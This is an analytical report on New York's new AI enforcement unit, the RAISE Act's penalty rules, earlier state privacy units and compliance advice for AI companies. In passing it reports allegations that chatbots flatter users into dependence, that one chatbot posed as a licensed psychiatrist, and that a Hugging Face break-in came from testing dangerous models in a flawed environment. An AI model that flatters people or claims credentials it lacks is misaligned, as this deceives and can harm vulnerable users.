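James's office has also listed older or narrower laws that the unit can use. They cover data security, deceptive business practices and the harmful distribution of intimate images, including those made with AI. The Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of a human performer. Investigators can often spot violations by watching the advertisement, so the act could add small, quick cases to the total.

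### How the unit may learn of violations

Incident reports will probably be the slowest source of investigations, because the definition of an incident is narrow and each report must pass through DIGIT before James sees it. Nobody outside the government will be able to tell during 2027 whether incident reports are producing investigations. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and DIGIT's first annual summary, due in January 2028, will contain only anonymized, combined figures.

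Anyone may report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, although DIGIT is required to review only those reports that come from developers. The chatbot law also requires James to run a website for public complaints about unsafe features. The website is likely to be the busiest channel, since a parent who finds an alarming conversation on a child's phone already has the evidence.

Workers are the best source of information about whether an AI developer has broken its framework or made false statements, because outsiders can rarely tell. The whistleblower portal that James promoted to AI workers in September will therefore matter more from January, when a developer can be penalized for skipping tests it promised to run. However, the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees who report must rely on other laws for protection against retaliation.

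The unit can also start with what is online, since frameworks, transparency reports and DIGIT's list of registered developers will all be public. If a company rewrites its framework and doesn't explain the change within 30 days, anyone who saved the old version can prove it.

### How the penalties add up

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer fails to report one incident and makes two false statements about its framework. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum depends on how a court counts:

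| How the court counts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| All three failures are one violation | $1 million |
| The two statements are one violation, the missed report another | $4 million |
| Each failure is a separate violation | $7 million |

The court might count the two statements as one violation if the company had posted the same sentence on two web pages, and as two if it had lied about testing in March and security in August. A company could also argue that a "subsequent" violation means one committed after a court has penalized it. On that reading, three separate violations in a first lawsuit would cost at most $1 million each, or $3 million in total.

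James could try to raise the count by treating each day of delay as a new violation. The report that arrived 11 days late would then carry a maximum penalty of $31 million by itself. She would probably lose that argument. The legislature wrote a daily penalty into the registration rules but left it out here, which suggests it did not want one.

Even a $7 million penalty would be only 1.4 percent of $500 million, the minimum revenue for a large developer. Penalties must also reflect how serious the violation was, so many would fall below the maximum. The biggest companies would worry less about the fine than about the internal documents that come out in an investigation and the lawsuits other states might then file.

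The chatbot law is different because it has no lower rate for first offenses and the number of violations can grow with the number of users. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. Suppose 1,000 unverified teenagers in New York each have ten conversations with a chatbot that claims to love them. The maximum penalty is $25,000 if the court counts the chatbot's design as a single violation, $25 million if it counts each teenager, and $250 million if it counts each conversation.

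The wording favors counting violations by teenager, because the unlawful act is providing unsafe features "to a covered user". But the definition of those features refers to what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, and James could use that phrase to argue for counting by conversation. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum sees a risk that the same phrase could make an operator liable for one unexpected output.

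She can also ask a court to order the company to give up its profits and destroy any algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data. For a company with one main model, that could cost more than any of these fines. Most operators would have good reason to settle before a judge decided which of the three ways of counting applies, so that question could stay open well beyond 2027.

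## Whether the unit is the first of its kind, and what earlier units did

Crowell & Moring called the ASSET unit "first-of-its-kind" in the title of its November alert. That is true only in a narrow sense, because California's attorney general was building an AI team nine months earlier. AI units are too new to show whether specialists bring more cases. The closest precedent is privacy teams, which attorneys general have been creating since the early 2010s. Those teams were often quick to sue, but Texas's largest settlements came from lawsuits filed before its team started.

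### California's AI program

In an interview on 17 February 2026, Rob Bonta said he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualized images made with Grok, and Bonta said that stopping the conduct would not excuse what the company had done.

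California legislators had tried to create such a program by law and failed. SB 69, a 2025 bill, would have required the state's Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, to designate an AI team and recruit or train lawyers and technical staff for it. The bill's author told the California Assembly that state institutions lacked the expertise to fully understand AI. Two committees approved the bill with no votes against it.

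The department then asked for 28 positions at a continuing cost of $7 million a year and could not do the work without new money, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and it went no further, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69*. Bonta began building a program anyway. Reuters gave no staffing figure, so he may have a handful of lawyers or close to the 28 people his department requested.

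The estimate is still a useful guide to what a serious AI team costs. It comes to about $250,000 per position, including outside consultants to train and advise the staff. The 28 positions were spread across civil, criminal and administrative divisions, so not all of the new staff would have been preparing lawsuits against AI companies. If New York spends much less on the ASSET unit, it will probably have to rely on outside experts for much of the technical work.

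California has since brought the most technically ambitious state case. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in before he subpoenaed OpenAI, and he said he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His lawsuit alleges that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the department's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026). To prove that, his lawyers will need to know what a sound test environment looks like. It is unclear whether the new program's staff built the case, but an office would want such staff for a case like this.

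### Other state AI bodies

New Jersey's Civil Rights Innovation Lab does a different job from the ASSET unit, though it sounds like an earlier version of it. The state's Division on Civil Rights, part of the AG's office, launched the lab in January 2025 to develop technology for the division's own use. One idea was an AI tool to find online job and housing advertisements that discriminate, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025). A separate effort, the Algorithmic Fairness Project, deals with discrimination caused by other people's AI, according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights and Technology*. It is closer to the ASSET unit, but it covers only discrimination and harassment.

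Utah's and North Carolina's AGs announced an AI task force in November 2025. It is run by a bipartisan nonprofit, the Attorney General Alliance, rather than by a single AG's office, and had held its first meeting by January 2026, according to JD Supra's *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026). North Carolina's AG, Jeff Jackson, said the task force was needed because "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place", as Kelley Drye reported. The task force can discuss cases and help states coordinate, but only its members can issue subpoenas or sue.

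OpenAI was one of its founding partners, and within a year 11 states had sued the company. Utah and North Carolina were not among them, but most states have not sued OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that the partnership had any effect.

Most other state AI offices do not enforce laws against companies. StateScoop reports that at least 46 states have put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but those officials manage how the government itself uses AI. Washington State's attorney general hosts an AI task force that the legislature created in 2024 to recommend policy.

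| Body | In an AG's office? | Permanent staff? | Power to bring cases? | AI as main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas privacy team (June 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, privacy |
| New Jersey's Innovation Lab (January 2025) | Yes | Unclear | Not its job, though its division can act | Yes, as a tool for the state's own work |
| Attorney General Alliance's task force (November 2025) | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
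| California's AI program (described February 2026) | Yes | Being built in February | Yes | Yes |
| ASSET unit (November 2026) | Yes | Still hiring | Yes | Mostly, along with scams and privacy |

(Strictly speaking, the power to sue belongs to the AG in each state, and the team does the work.)

Only California's program resembles the ASSET unit on all four points, and it is older. New York was therefore not the first AG's office to build an AI team, but ASSET is probably the first formally launched AI enforcement unit in such an office. James gave her unit a name, a head, a place in the organization and lead responsibility for enforcing a specific law on frontier developers. Bonta described a program for building expertise, and his office may have divided that work among several existing teams.

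StateScoop described the unit more carefully, without claiming that it was the first. It wrote that New York was adding "a different dimension" to state oversight with a team dedicated to enforcement.

Whether New York's unit is the first of its kind matters little for a forecast of investigations. California subpoenaed and sued OpenAI before New York had an AI unit, and it would make little difference to companies that received a demand from California Attorney General Rob Bonta whether it came from a "program" or a "unit".

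### How quickly privacy units brought cases

Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, announced a Privacy Enforcement and Protection Unit in July 2012 and assigned six prosecutors to it. In Connecticut, George Jepsen set up a privacy task force in 2011 and replaced it with a permanent department in 2015. In Texas, Ken Paxton started a team inside his Consumer Protection Division in June 2024.

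| | California | Connecticut | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2012 | September 2011 (task force), March 2015 (department) | June 2024 |
| Earlier privacy work | Agreement with six app-store companies, February 2012 | Lawsuit against the insurer Health Net, January 2010 | Lawsuits against Meta and Google, 2022 |
| First major new lawsuit | Delta Air Lines, after 20 weeks | No clear first case | General Motors, after 10 weeks |
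| Large settlements since | $93 million from Google (2023) | $18.5 million from Target, shared with other states (2017) | $1.4 billion from Meta (2024), $1.375 billion from Google (2025) |

If the ASSET unit worked at the same speed as the Texas and California teams, it would file its first lawsuit between late January and early April 2027. That is possible, but both of those teams' lawsuits concerned conduct that was already visible. Harris sued Delta because its phone app had no privacy policy, which anyone could check by opening the app. Paxton sued General Motors for selling data about people's driving, which newspapers had exposed a few months earlier. An early ASSET lawsuit is therefore more likely to involve a scam, an undisclosed synthetic performer or a chatbot's replies than a safety test that a developer skipped.

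The Delta case is good evidence that specialists can make use of a neglected law. California had required online services to post privacy policies since 2004, but the state did not sue under that law for more than eight years. Harris brought the first suit, against Delta, less than five months after her office created a privacy unit.

Harris lost, however. A judge dismissed the case in 2013 because a 1978 federal law deregulating airlines preempted the state's claim, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. James faces a similar risk if an AI company in a heavily regulated industry, such as banking or aviation, finds an old federal statute that covers its conduct.

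### Cases the units inherited

The two Texas settlements total nearly $2.8 billion and far exceed anything the California or Connecticut teams have won. However, they are poor evidence of what a new team can do, because Paxton sued both companies in 2022, before he announced the team. Meta settled eight weeks after the announcement, and Google settled the following May. The new staff may have helped to finish the cases.

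Connecticut's record has the same problem. Jepsen's predecessor, Richard Blumenthal, began a multistate investigation in 2010 into Google's Street View cars, which had collected data from people's home wireless networks. Jepsen's office, which by then had a privacy task force, announced the $7 million settlement in 2013. The Target settlement came two years after the permanent department opened, but the data breach behind it dated from 2013, so one might reasonably credit the task force with that case and give the department only part of the credit.

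Without the cases it inherited, the Texas team's record is more modest but still busy. Paxton's office sued General Motors in August 2024, the insurer Allstate in January 2025, and five television makers in December 2025 over software that tracks what people watch. Before the team existed, the office had brought its major privacy suits against Meta and Google, all in 2022. The pace probably rose, but there are too few cases in either period to tell by how much.

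In New York, James was already investigating OpenAI and Instacart before the ASSET unit existed, so a 2027 settlement with either company would be very weak evidence that creating the unit led to more cases.

### Why the privacy record can't prove cause

Even the cases that began after a unit opened might have happened without it. AGs usually create a unit when they have already decided to act, so the unit and the cases can both result from that decision. Harris had already made clear that California's privacy-policy law applied to phone apps, and she made her agreement with the app-store companies five months before she announced the state's unit. Paxton opened his investigation of carmakers two days after he announced his team, which is much too soon for the team to have thought of it. Bonta wrote to xAI before he told Reuters about his AI program.

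New laws and new money also make it harder to tell how much of any increase in cases came from the specialists, because a simple before-and-after count can't separate their effects. Texas's general privacy law took effect less than four weeks after Paxton announced his team. Cleary Gottlieb describes a similar combination in earlier state enforcement, when California and New York gave their AGs more resources and strengthened their laws. California passed a broad privacy act, and New York allowed more time to bring cases under the Martin Act, its securities fraud law.

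The General Motors case avoids part of this problem, because Paxton sued under the old Deceptive Trade Practices Act rather than the new privacy law. But the newspaper reports gave him a strong reason to sue whether or not he had a privacy team.

Privacy enforcement also gives a rough idea of how long an office that already has specialists takes to reach a first settlement under a new law. California's privacy unit was eight years old when the AG could first enforce the state's broad privacy act, in July 2020. The first public settlement under that act came more than two years later, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Connecticut's privacy law took effect in July 2023, and in July 2025 the state announced its first settlement under it, $85,000 from the ticket seller TicketNetwork.

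Both laws at first required the AG to let companies fix violations before facing penalties, so some of the early work never became a public case. Still, these examples suggest that New York could be busy with RAISE Act investigations throughout 2027 without reaching a settlement.

Of the 12 states that sued chatbot companies in 2026, California was building an AI program and Texas had a privacy team, but most of the others apparently had no specialized AI staff. States therefore didn't need specialists to sue, though specialists may have improved the evidence in California's lawsuit. Hiring more of them could strengthen states' cases without greatly increasing the number of cases.

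An ideal test would compare two states with similar laws, budgets and politics where only one has an AI unit. New York and California would otherwise be the obvious pair, but both now have AI specialists.

### How slowly other states copied them

The law firms' national forecast would be much stronger if other AGs quickly created units like New York's. State privacy units mostly spread slowly. Maryland's AG, Doug Gansler, announced an Internet Privacy Unit in January 2013, six months after Harris announced California's. But Massachusetts didn't create its data privacy division until 2020, and Texas and New Hampshire followed in 2024, 12 years after California.

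These states also may not have been copying anyone. New Hampshire's attorney general set up his unit a few months before the state's new privacy law took effect. Texas followed the same sequence, and so has New York, with the RAISE Act. New AI units are therefore most likely where an AI law is about to take effect, and less likely where officials have only read about the ASSET unit.

AI units could spread faster than privacy units did, since AI is a bigger political issue than phone apps were in 2012. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, told Reuters that harm from AI and social media was "the consumer protection fight of our time" and was shaping up to be a bigger battle than opioids. But Tong already has a privacy department that could take AI cases, and Texas has a privacy team that could do the same. In states like these, AI investigations could increase a great deal without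 a new unit.

States without such a team face the cost problem that stopped SB 69. Engineers who can examine a frontier model are expensive, and even California's legislature would not pay for 28 positions. Based on the privacy record, one to three new AI units in AG offices by the end of 2027 seems a reasonable guess, and ten would be a surprise. Any large national increase in investigations in 2027 would therefore have to come mostly from offices that have changed little since 2026.

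## The advice to companies that develop or use AI

The law firms that expect more investigations advise companies to prepare before one begins. Most of their advice would help a company avoid misleading the public, or defend itself once an AG starts asking questions. It would help much less against the most serious claims of 2026, which concern how OpenAI and Character.AI designed their chatbots.

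Benesch published one of the fuller lists in June. It advises companies to:

- keep an inventory of their AI systems and what each is for
- sort the systems by risk and deal with the high-impact ones first
- make clear who is accountable for them
- keep records of how they were designed, tested and monitored
- describe consumer-facing AI accurately
- follow what AGs are doing, separately and together

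Benesch advises companies to build these measures for several states at once, because a settlement can force nationwide changes even where the states' laws differ. Gibson Dunn adds that companies should plan for coalitions of AGs from both parties. In 2026, Republican AGs generally did not share the Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation.

Holtzman Vogel's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* recommends that a company find "the handful of issues" most likely to cause serious legal or reputational trouble and keep a record showing that it dealt with them responsibly. Although the company could pick the wrong issues, this seems a better place to start for a business with one or two lawyers than a full inventory, which could take months and would contain mostly harmless entries.

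### Frontier developers

The RAISE Act requires the largest developers to register with DIGIT by 1 January. The forms are simple, but a developer should choose its three required contacts carefully. These contacts will answer the state's questions, and one who doesn't know what the company has published could easily contradict it.

Meeting the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents takes more preparation. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their whole incident process around New York's limit, since California's is much longer. A company could lose most of the 72 hours over a weekend if nobody with the authority to file is working.

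So the developer needs someone on call who can make the decision, and a record of who learned what and when. That record is its best defence if the state later argues that the developer knew earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the developer can file an incomplete report and then amend it.

But an incident process that covered only reportable incidents would be too narrow. The RAISE Act might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but states sued over it anyway. In its lawsuit, California also emphasizes the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators but had not disclosed. A log giving the reason for each disclosure decision would help to prove an innocent explanation if there is one, but would help California if there isn't.

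The developer's public statements also have to match what it does. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) describes the RAISE Act as a two-sided disclosure regime, in which some documents go to the public and others only to the state. Suppose a developer promises in its public framework that outside experts will test every model before release, but tells DIGIT in a confidential risk summary in April that it skipped the tests for one model to meet a deadline. An investigator could build most of a case from those two documents.

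To prevent this, someone has to compare the framework, the filings and the marketing before they go out. The check should also cover executives' public statements, because Florida's complaint quotes Altman's praise of GPT-5.

This advice also encourages companies to promise less, because that is the easiest way to make promises match practice. A lawyer who sees the framework mainly as a source of liability will want to cut every specific commitment the law does not require. That would reduce the company's liability, but the public would learn less about how it manages its risks.

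### Deployers

Most businesses fall outside the RAISE Act. They may still encounter it through vendor diligence, the checks companies make on their suppliers, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Their own liability comes from older laws and remains even if they buy the AI from someone else.

A state's case over AI can involve ordinary problems, like those a careless clerk would cause by losing tenants' repair requests. In May 2025, the Pennsylvania arm of a Las Vegas rental management company paid the state to settle allegations that its AI platform had contributed to delayed repairs and the rental of unsafe housing, according to the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight.

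A company can't tell which laws its AI might break until it has an inventory of the AI it uses or develops. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that regulators are focusing on systems that handle sensitive consumer data, make consequential decisions, produce misleading claims, or do work normally reserved for licensed professionals. A tool that summarizes meetings would usually be a much lower priority than one that screens tenants.

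The inventory should record what each tool does as well as its name. On 19 November, a plaintiff brought a class action against Talview, whose interview software allegedly analyzes applicants' faces, speech and behavior to judge whether they are truthful. According to Crowell & Moring, the complaint calls this an unlawful lie detector test under Massachusetts law. The suit is private and targets the supplier, but an employer that had listed the product as "video interviews" would not have known from its inventory that it might be using a lie detector.

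Buchalter's *The AG Line* (2026) says a company risks a deception case if it overstates what its AI can do or relies on unreliable outputs. To guard against this, a company can keep the test results that support each marketing claim. A deployer also has to repeat the test when its supplier changes the model, because 95 percent accuracy in last year's version is weak evidence of this year's accuracy.

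**Protection of minors.** For many businesses, the most reliable step is to limit what the chatbot will talk about. New York's AI companion law exempts customer service and internal tools, according to *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* (Cunningham, Witt and Acheson, 2026). The state's newer law on chatbots and minors exempts customer service bots only if they stay on their subject. A furniture shop whose bot discusses only furniture therefore faces little risk under either law.

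A business that wants a more sociable chatbot has much more to do. In New York, it will need to check users' ages or remove the banned features. California's new Adam's Law requires companion chatbot operators to commission independent child safety audits and assess their risks every year. They must also tell parents when a child turns off safety settings, as Crowell & Moring explains.

Benesch recommends that contracts with AI suppliers include audit rights and a clear division of responsibilities. Gordon Rees' *New York’s RAISE Act Sets the Pace for State-Level AI Oversight* also treats these contracts as part of a deployer's preparation. The most useful terms would probably require the supplier to keep conversation logs, warn of model changes, and help answer an attorney general's questions.

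A supplier's promise to cover the deployer's losses is useful too, but the AG can still sue the deployer and ask a court to stop it from using the product. The promise is worth little if the supplier runs out of money, as Character.AI did. A small retailer is also unlikely to persuade one of the largest AI companies to change its standard contract.

Benesch says a company's ability to show how it tested its AI and reduced the risks can "significantly affect outcomes". For example, a lender could test whether its software rejects applicants of one race more often than similar applicants of another, then record what it changed. Gordon Rees points companies to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as a structure for this work.

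These records can also hurt the company. If the lender finds a large gap and doesn't change the software for a year, the test becomes some of the AG's best evidence. It might also raise the penalty in a state that punishes willful violations more heavily. The lender should still test, because otherwise the discrimination would continue and an AG could find it anyway. But it should test only if someone has the authority and budget to act on the results.

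### How the advice fares against the 2026 lawsuits

Arizona's five groups of allegations, and one each from Montana and California, provide a rough test of how much the firms' advice would have achieved.

| Allegation | Most relevant advice | Would it have answered the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about safety and suitability for teenagers (Arizona) | Check public claims against evidence | Mostly yes |
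| Hidden designs that make users dependent (Arizona) | Accurate disclosure | Only the claim that OpenAI hid them |
| A dangerous, addictive product with poor age checks (Arizona) | Testing, protection of minors | Only if OpenAI changed the product |
| Unlicensed and inaccurate professional advice (Arizona) | Risk tiers, testing | Only if OpenAI limited the answers |
| Insecure test environments and hidden hacking incidents (Arizona) | Incident process | The hiding, but not the poor security |
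| Use of minors' data without consent (Montana) | Inventory, protection of minors | Only if OpenAI got consent or stopped |
| Advanced models developed without adequate safeguards (California) | Testing, clear accountability | Only if OpenAI added safeguards or delayed the work |

The advice works best for the first row of the table. OpenAI controlled what it told parents and wrote in app stores, and it could have removed any statement that its own tests contradicted. A marketing review might also have reduced the possible penalties in Iowa. Iowa's complaint cites OpenAI's events for older adults as evidence that the company targets them, which could bring higher penalties, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

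Disclosure helps much less with the second and third rows. If OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT tends to flatter them, it would be harder to say that the company had hidden this, but a lonely 14-year-old might become just as dependent on ChatGPT after reading the warning. Part of the legal test for unfairness is whether people could reasonably avoid the injury, and a court may doubt that a child could do so by reading a notice.

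Allegations about professional advice are the most likely to affect deployers, because a clinic or bank could face the same claim over its chatbot. In May 2026, Pennsylvania asked for preliminary injunctions against an AI company over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to Benesch. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page would be a poor response to such a claim if the chatbot told patients it had a license, so the operator would have to stop the chatbot from saying that.

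In Character.AI's bankruptcy, an ambiguous privacy policy led the judge to appoint a privacy ombudsman, Crowell & Moring reports. A clearer policy might have avoided an argument over what the company could do with users' data, though it would not have made the chatbots safer.

Changing the product isn't a complete defence either. Kentucky and the eight states that sued in October brought their cases even though Character.AI and OpenAI had recently tightened their protections for minors. Both companies made these changes after the alleged conduct, so the cases show only that a late change may not prevent a lawsuit. It could still reduce the penalty or make an injunction harder to justify.

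All these lawsuits are against companies that build chatbots, so they are a weak test of the advice to companies that use AI. The likely problems for those companies (biased decisions, inflated claims, neglected tenants) hardly appear in the lawsuits.

### What a deployer should do with a subpoena

Kelley Drye's September course on AI inquiries covered how to judge the legal risk (including from other states), protect confidential legal advice, narrow the demand, and resolve the matter cooperatively. One of the teachers, Abby Stempson, wrote the consumer protection chapter of the AGs' handbook.

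Suppose a chain of 60 pharmacies in New York and New Jersey has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chain licenses the model from a large developer and advertises the answers as "checked by pharmacists". On 1 March 2027, James's office subpoenas the chain for every chatbot conversation since launch, all test results and all advertising.

To preserve evidence, the chain should turn off any automatic deletion on the first day. If its system erases conversations after 30 days, each day of delay destroys another day of evidence. The chain should also ask the developer to keep its logs and tell staff not to delete messages about the chatbot. Deleting records after a subpoena arrives could easily get the chain into more trouble than a misleading advertisement. If the chatbot is giving dangerous answers, the chain should save the old instructions and settings, then fix it immediately.

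**Companies should protect their legal advice.** Attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The chain can normally withhold a memo from its lawyer on whether the advertisement was legal. A spreadsheet showing how many answers the pharmacists checked is a business record, and copying a lawyer when emailing it does not make it privileged.

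Holtzman Vogel offers "privileged investigations readiness reviews", which let a company look for problems with less risk of creating evidence that the state could use. But a company usually can't show an AG the favorable parts of a privileged review and withhold the rest. If the chain wants to prove that it tested the chatbot carefully, it should keep the test results separate from its lawyers' opinion of them.

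**Companies can try to narrow the request.** The state may well start with a very broad demand. The FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes. Crowell & Moring says it tries to "get in front of regulators early and often" to narrow and contain an investigation.

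For the pharmacy chain, that might mean calling the investigators in the first week to ask what prompted the subpoena. If the chatbot has had two million conversations and the investigators are mainly worried about wrong doses, the chain could offer all its advertising, its test results, and a random sample of 2,000 conversations about doses, with customers' names removed. The investigators would get useful evidence within weeks and could ask for more if the sample looked bad.

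The chain should be honest about how it chose the sample. If it left out the worst conversations and a former employee told the state, it would lose the investigators' trust and probably face a much wider demand. Refusing to cooperate would be risky too, since New York courts set a low threshold for enforcing the AG's subpoenas.

**The chain should find out which other states are involved.** Its lawyer can ask James's office whether it is working with others, though the office may not answer. The developer may know more, because a problem with the model could affect its other customers. Until the chain finds out, it should assume that New Jersey will read whatever it tells New York, and give both the same account.

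This chain would gain very little by asking for a multistate action, because it operates in only two states. Asking for one makes sense for a business that has customers in 50 states and has already received a dozen subpoenas.

By the end of March, the chain should know whether pharmacists checked the answers, and it can then decide whether to settle. If pharmacists checked only a few hundred before launch, the advertisement is hard to defend, and an early settlement is probably wise. The chain could drop the claim, pay a penalty and agree to send questions about doses to a pharmacist.

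A company that signs an assurance of discontinuance should promise only what it can deliver, because breaking the assurance would make the state's original case much easier to prove. For example, a pharmacy can promise that a person will answer questions about doses, since no chatbot operator can safely promise that its AI will never give a wrong dose.

If the chain has records showing that its pharmacists checked the answers, it has good reason to hold out. The state might still argue that the chatbot was practicing pharmacy without a license. The chain might reasonably ask a court to decide, unless the case would cost more than the chatbot is worth to it.

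### Whether the advice is worth paying for

Much of this advice is generic. In a November 2025 article on Mondaq, Kelley Drye told companies using AI to "remain vigilant in monitoring state-level activity" and adjust their practices. The same advice would have applied to data privacy in 2015. Several of Benesch's six steps would also suit almost any regulated product, and none specifies which chatbot features to remove.

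The firms that recommend preparation also sell it, as Holtzman Vogel does with its readiness reviews. But Holtzman Vogel also warns against a "cumbersome compliance structure", which one would not expect from a firm trying to sell as much work as possible. Generic advice can also be correct. Lawyers often tell companies to check their advertising, and Arizona's claims about false safety statements are a good reason to do so.

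The best reply to the objection is that preparation costs less than a multistate case. Benesch points out that a coalition can combine claims from many states. Character.AI partly blamed legal and regulatory pressures for its bankruptcy, but nothing suggests that better preparation would have saved it.

None of the firms gives figures for what prepared and unprepared companies pay. None of the past cases that Crowell & Moring lists involves AI. In one, California agreed to close its investigation of a client over groundwater contamination, but the firm does not say whether the client had prepared. Good evidence would be hard to collect because the public rarely hears about an investigation that a well-prepared company persuaded an AG to drop.

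Whether preparation pays for itself depends on how likely an investigation is, as some invented figures show. Suppose that preparation costs $150,000 and a multistate investigation costs $3 million, including any settlement. If preparation works only by making an investigation less likely, it has to reduce the chance by at least five percentage points to pay for itself. That is plausible for a chatbot company popular with teenagers, which might face a 20 percent chance of an investigation in 2027. If a regional furniture retailer faces a 1 percent chance, removing the risk entirely would be worth only $30,000.

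Preparation can also reduce the cost of an investigation, so these sums somewhat understate the value of preparing. Even so, New York's new AI unit gives the retailer little reason to buy a full governance program. The retailer could spend a few days listing its AI tools, checking that its advertisements are true, and asking its chatbot questions a teenager might ask.
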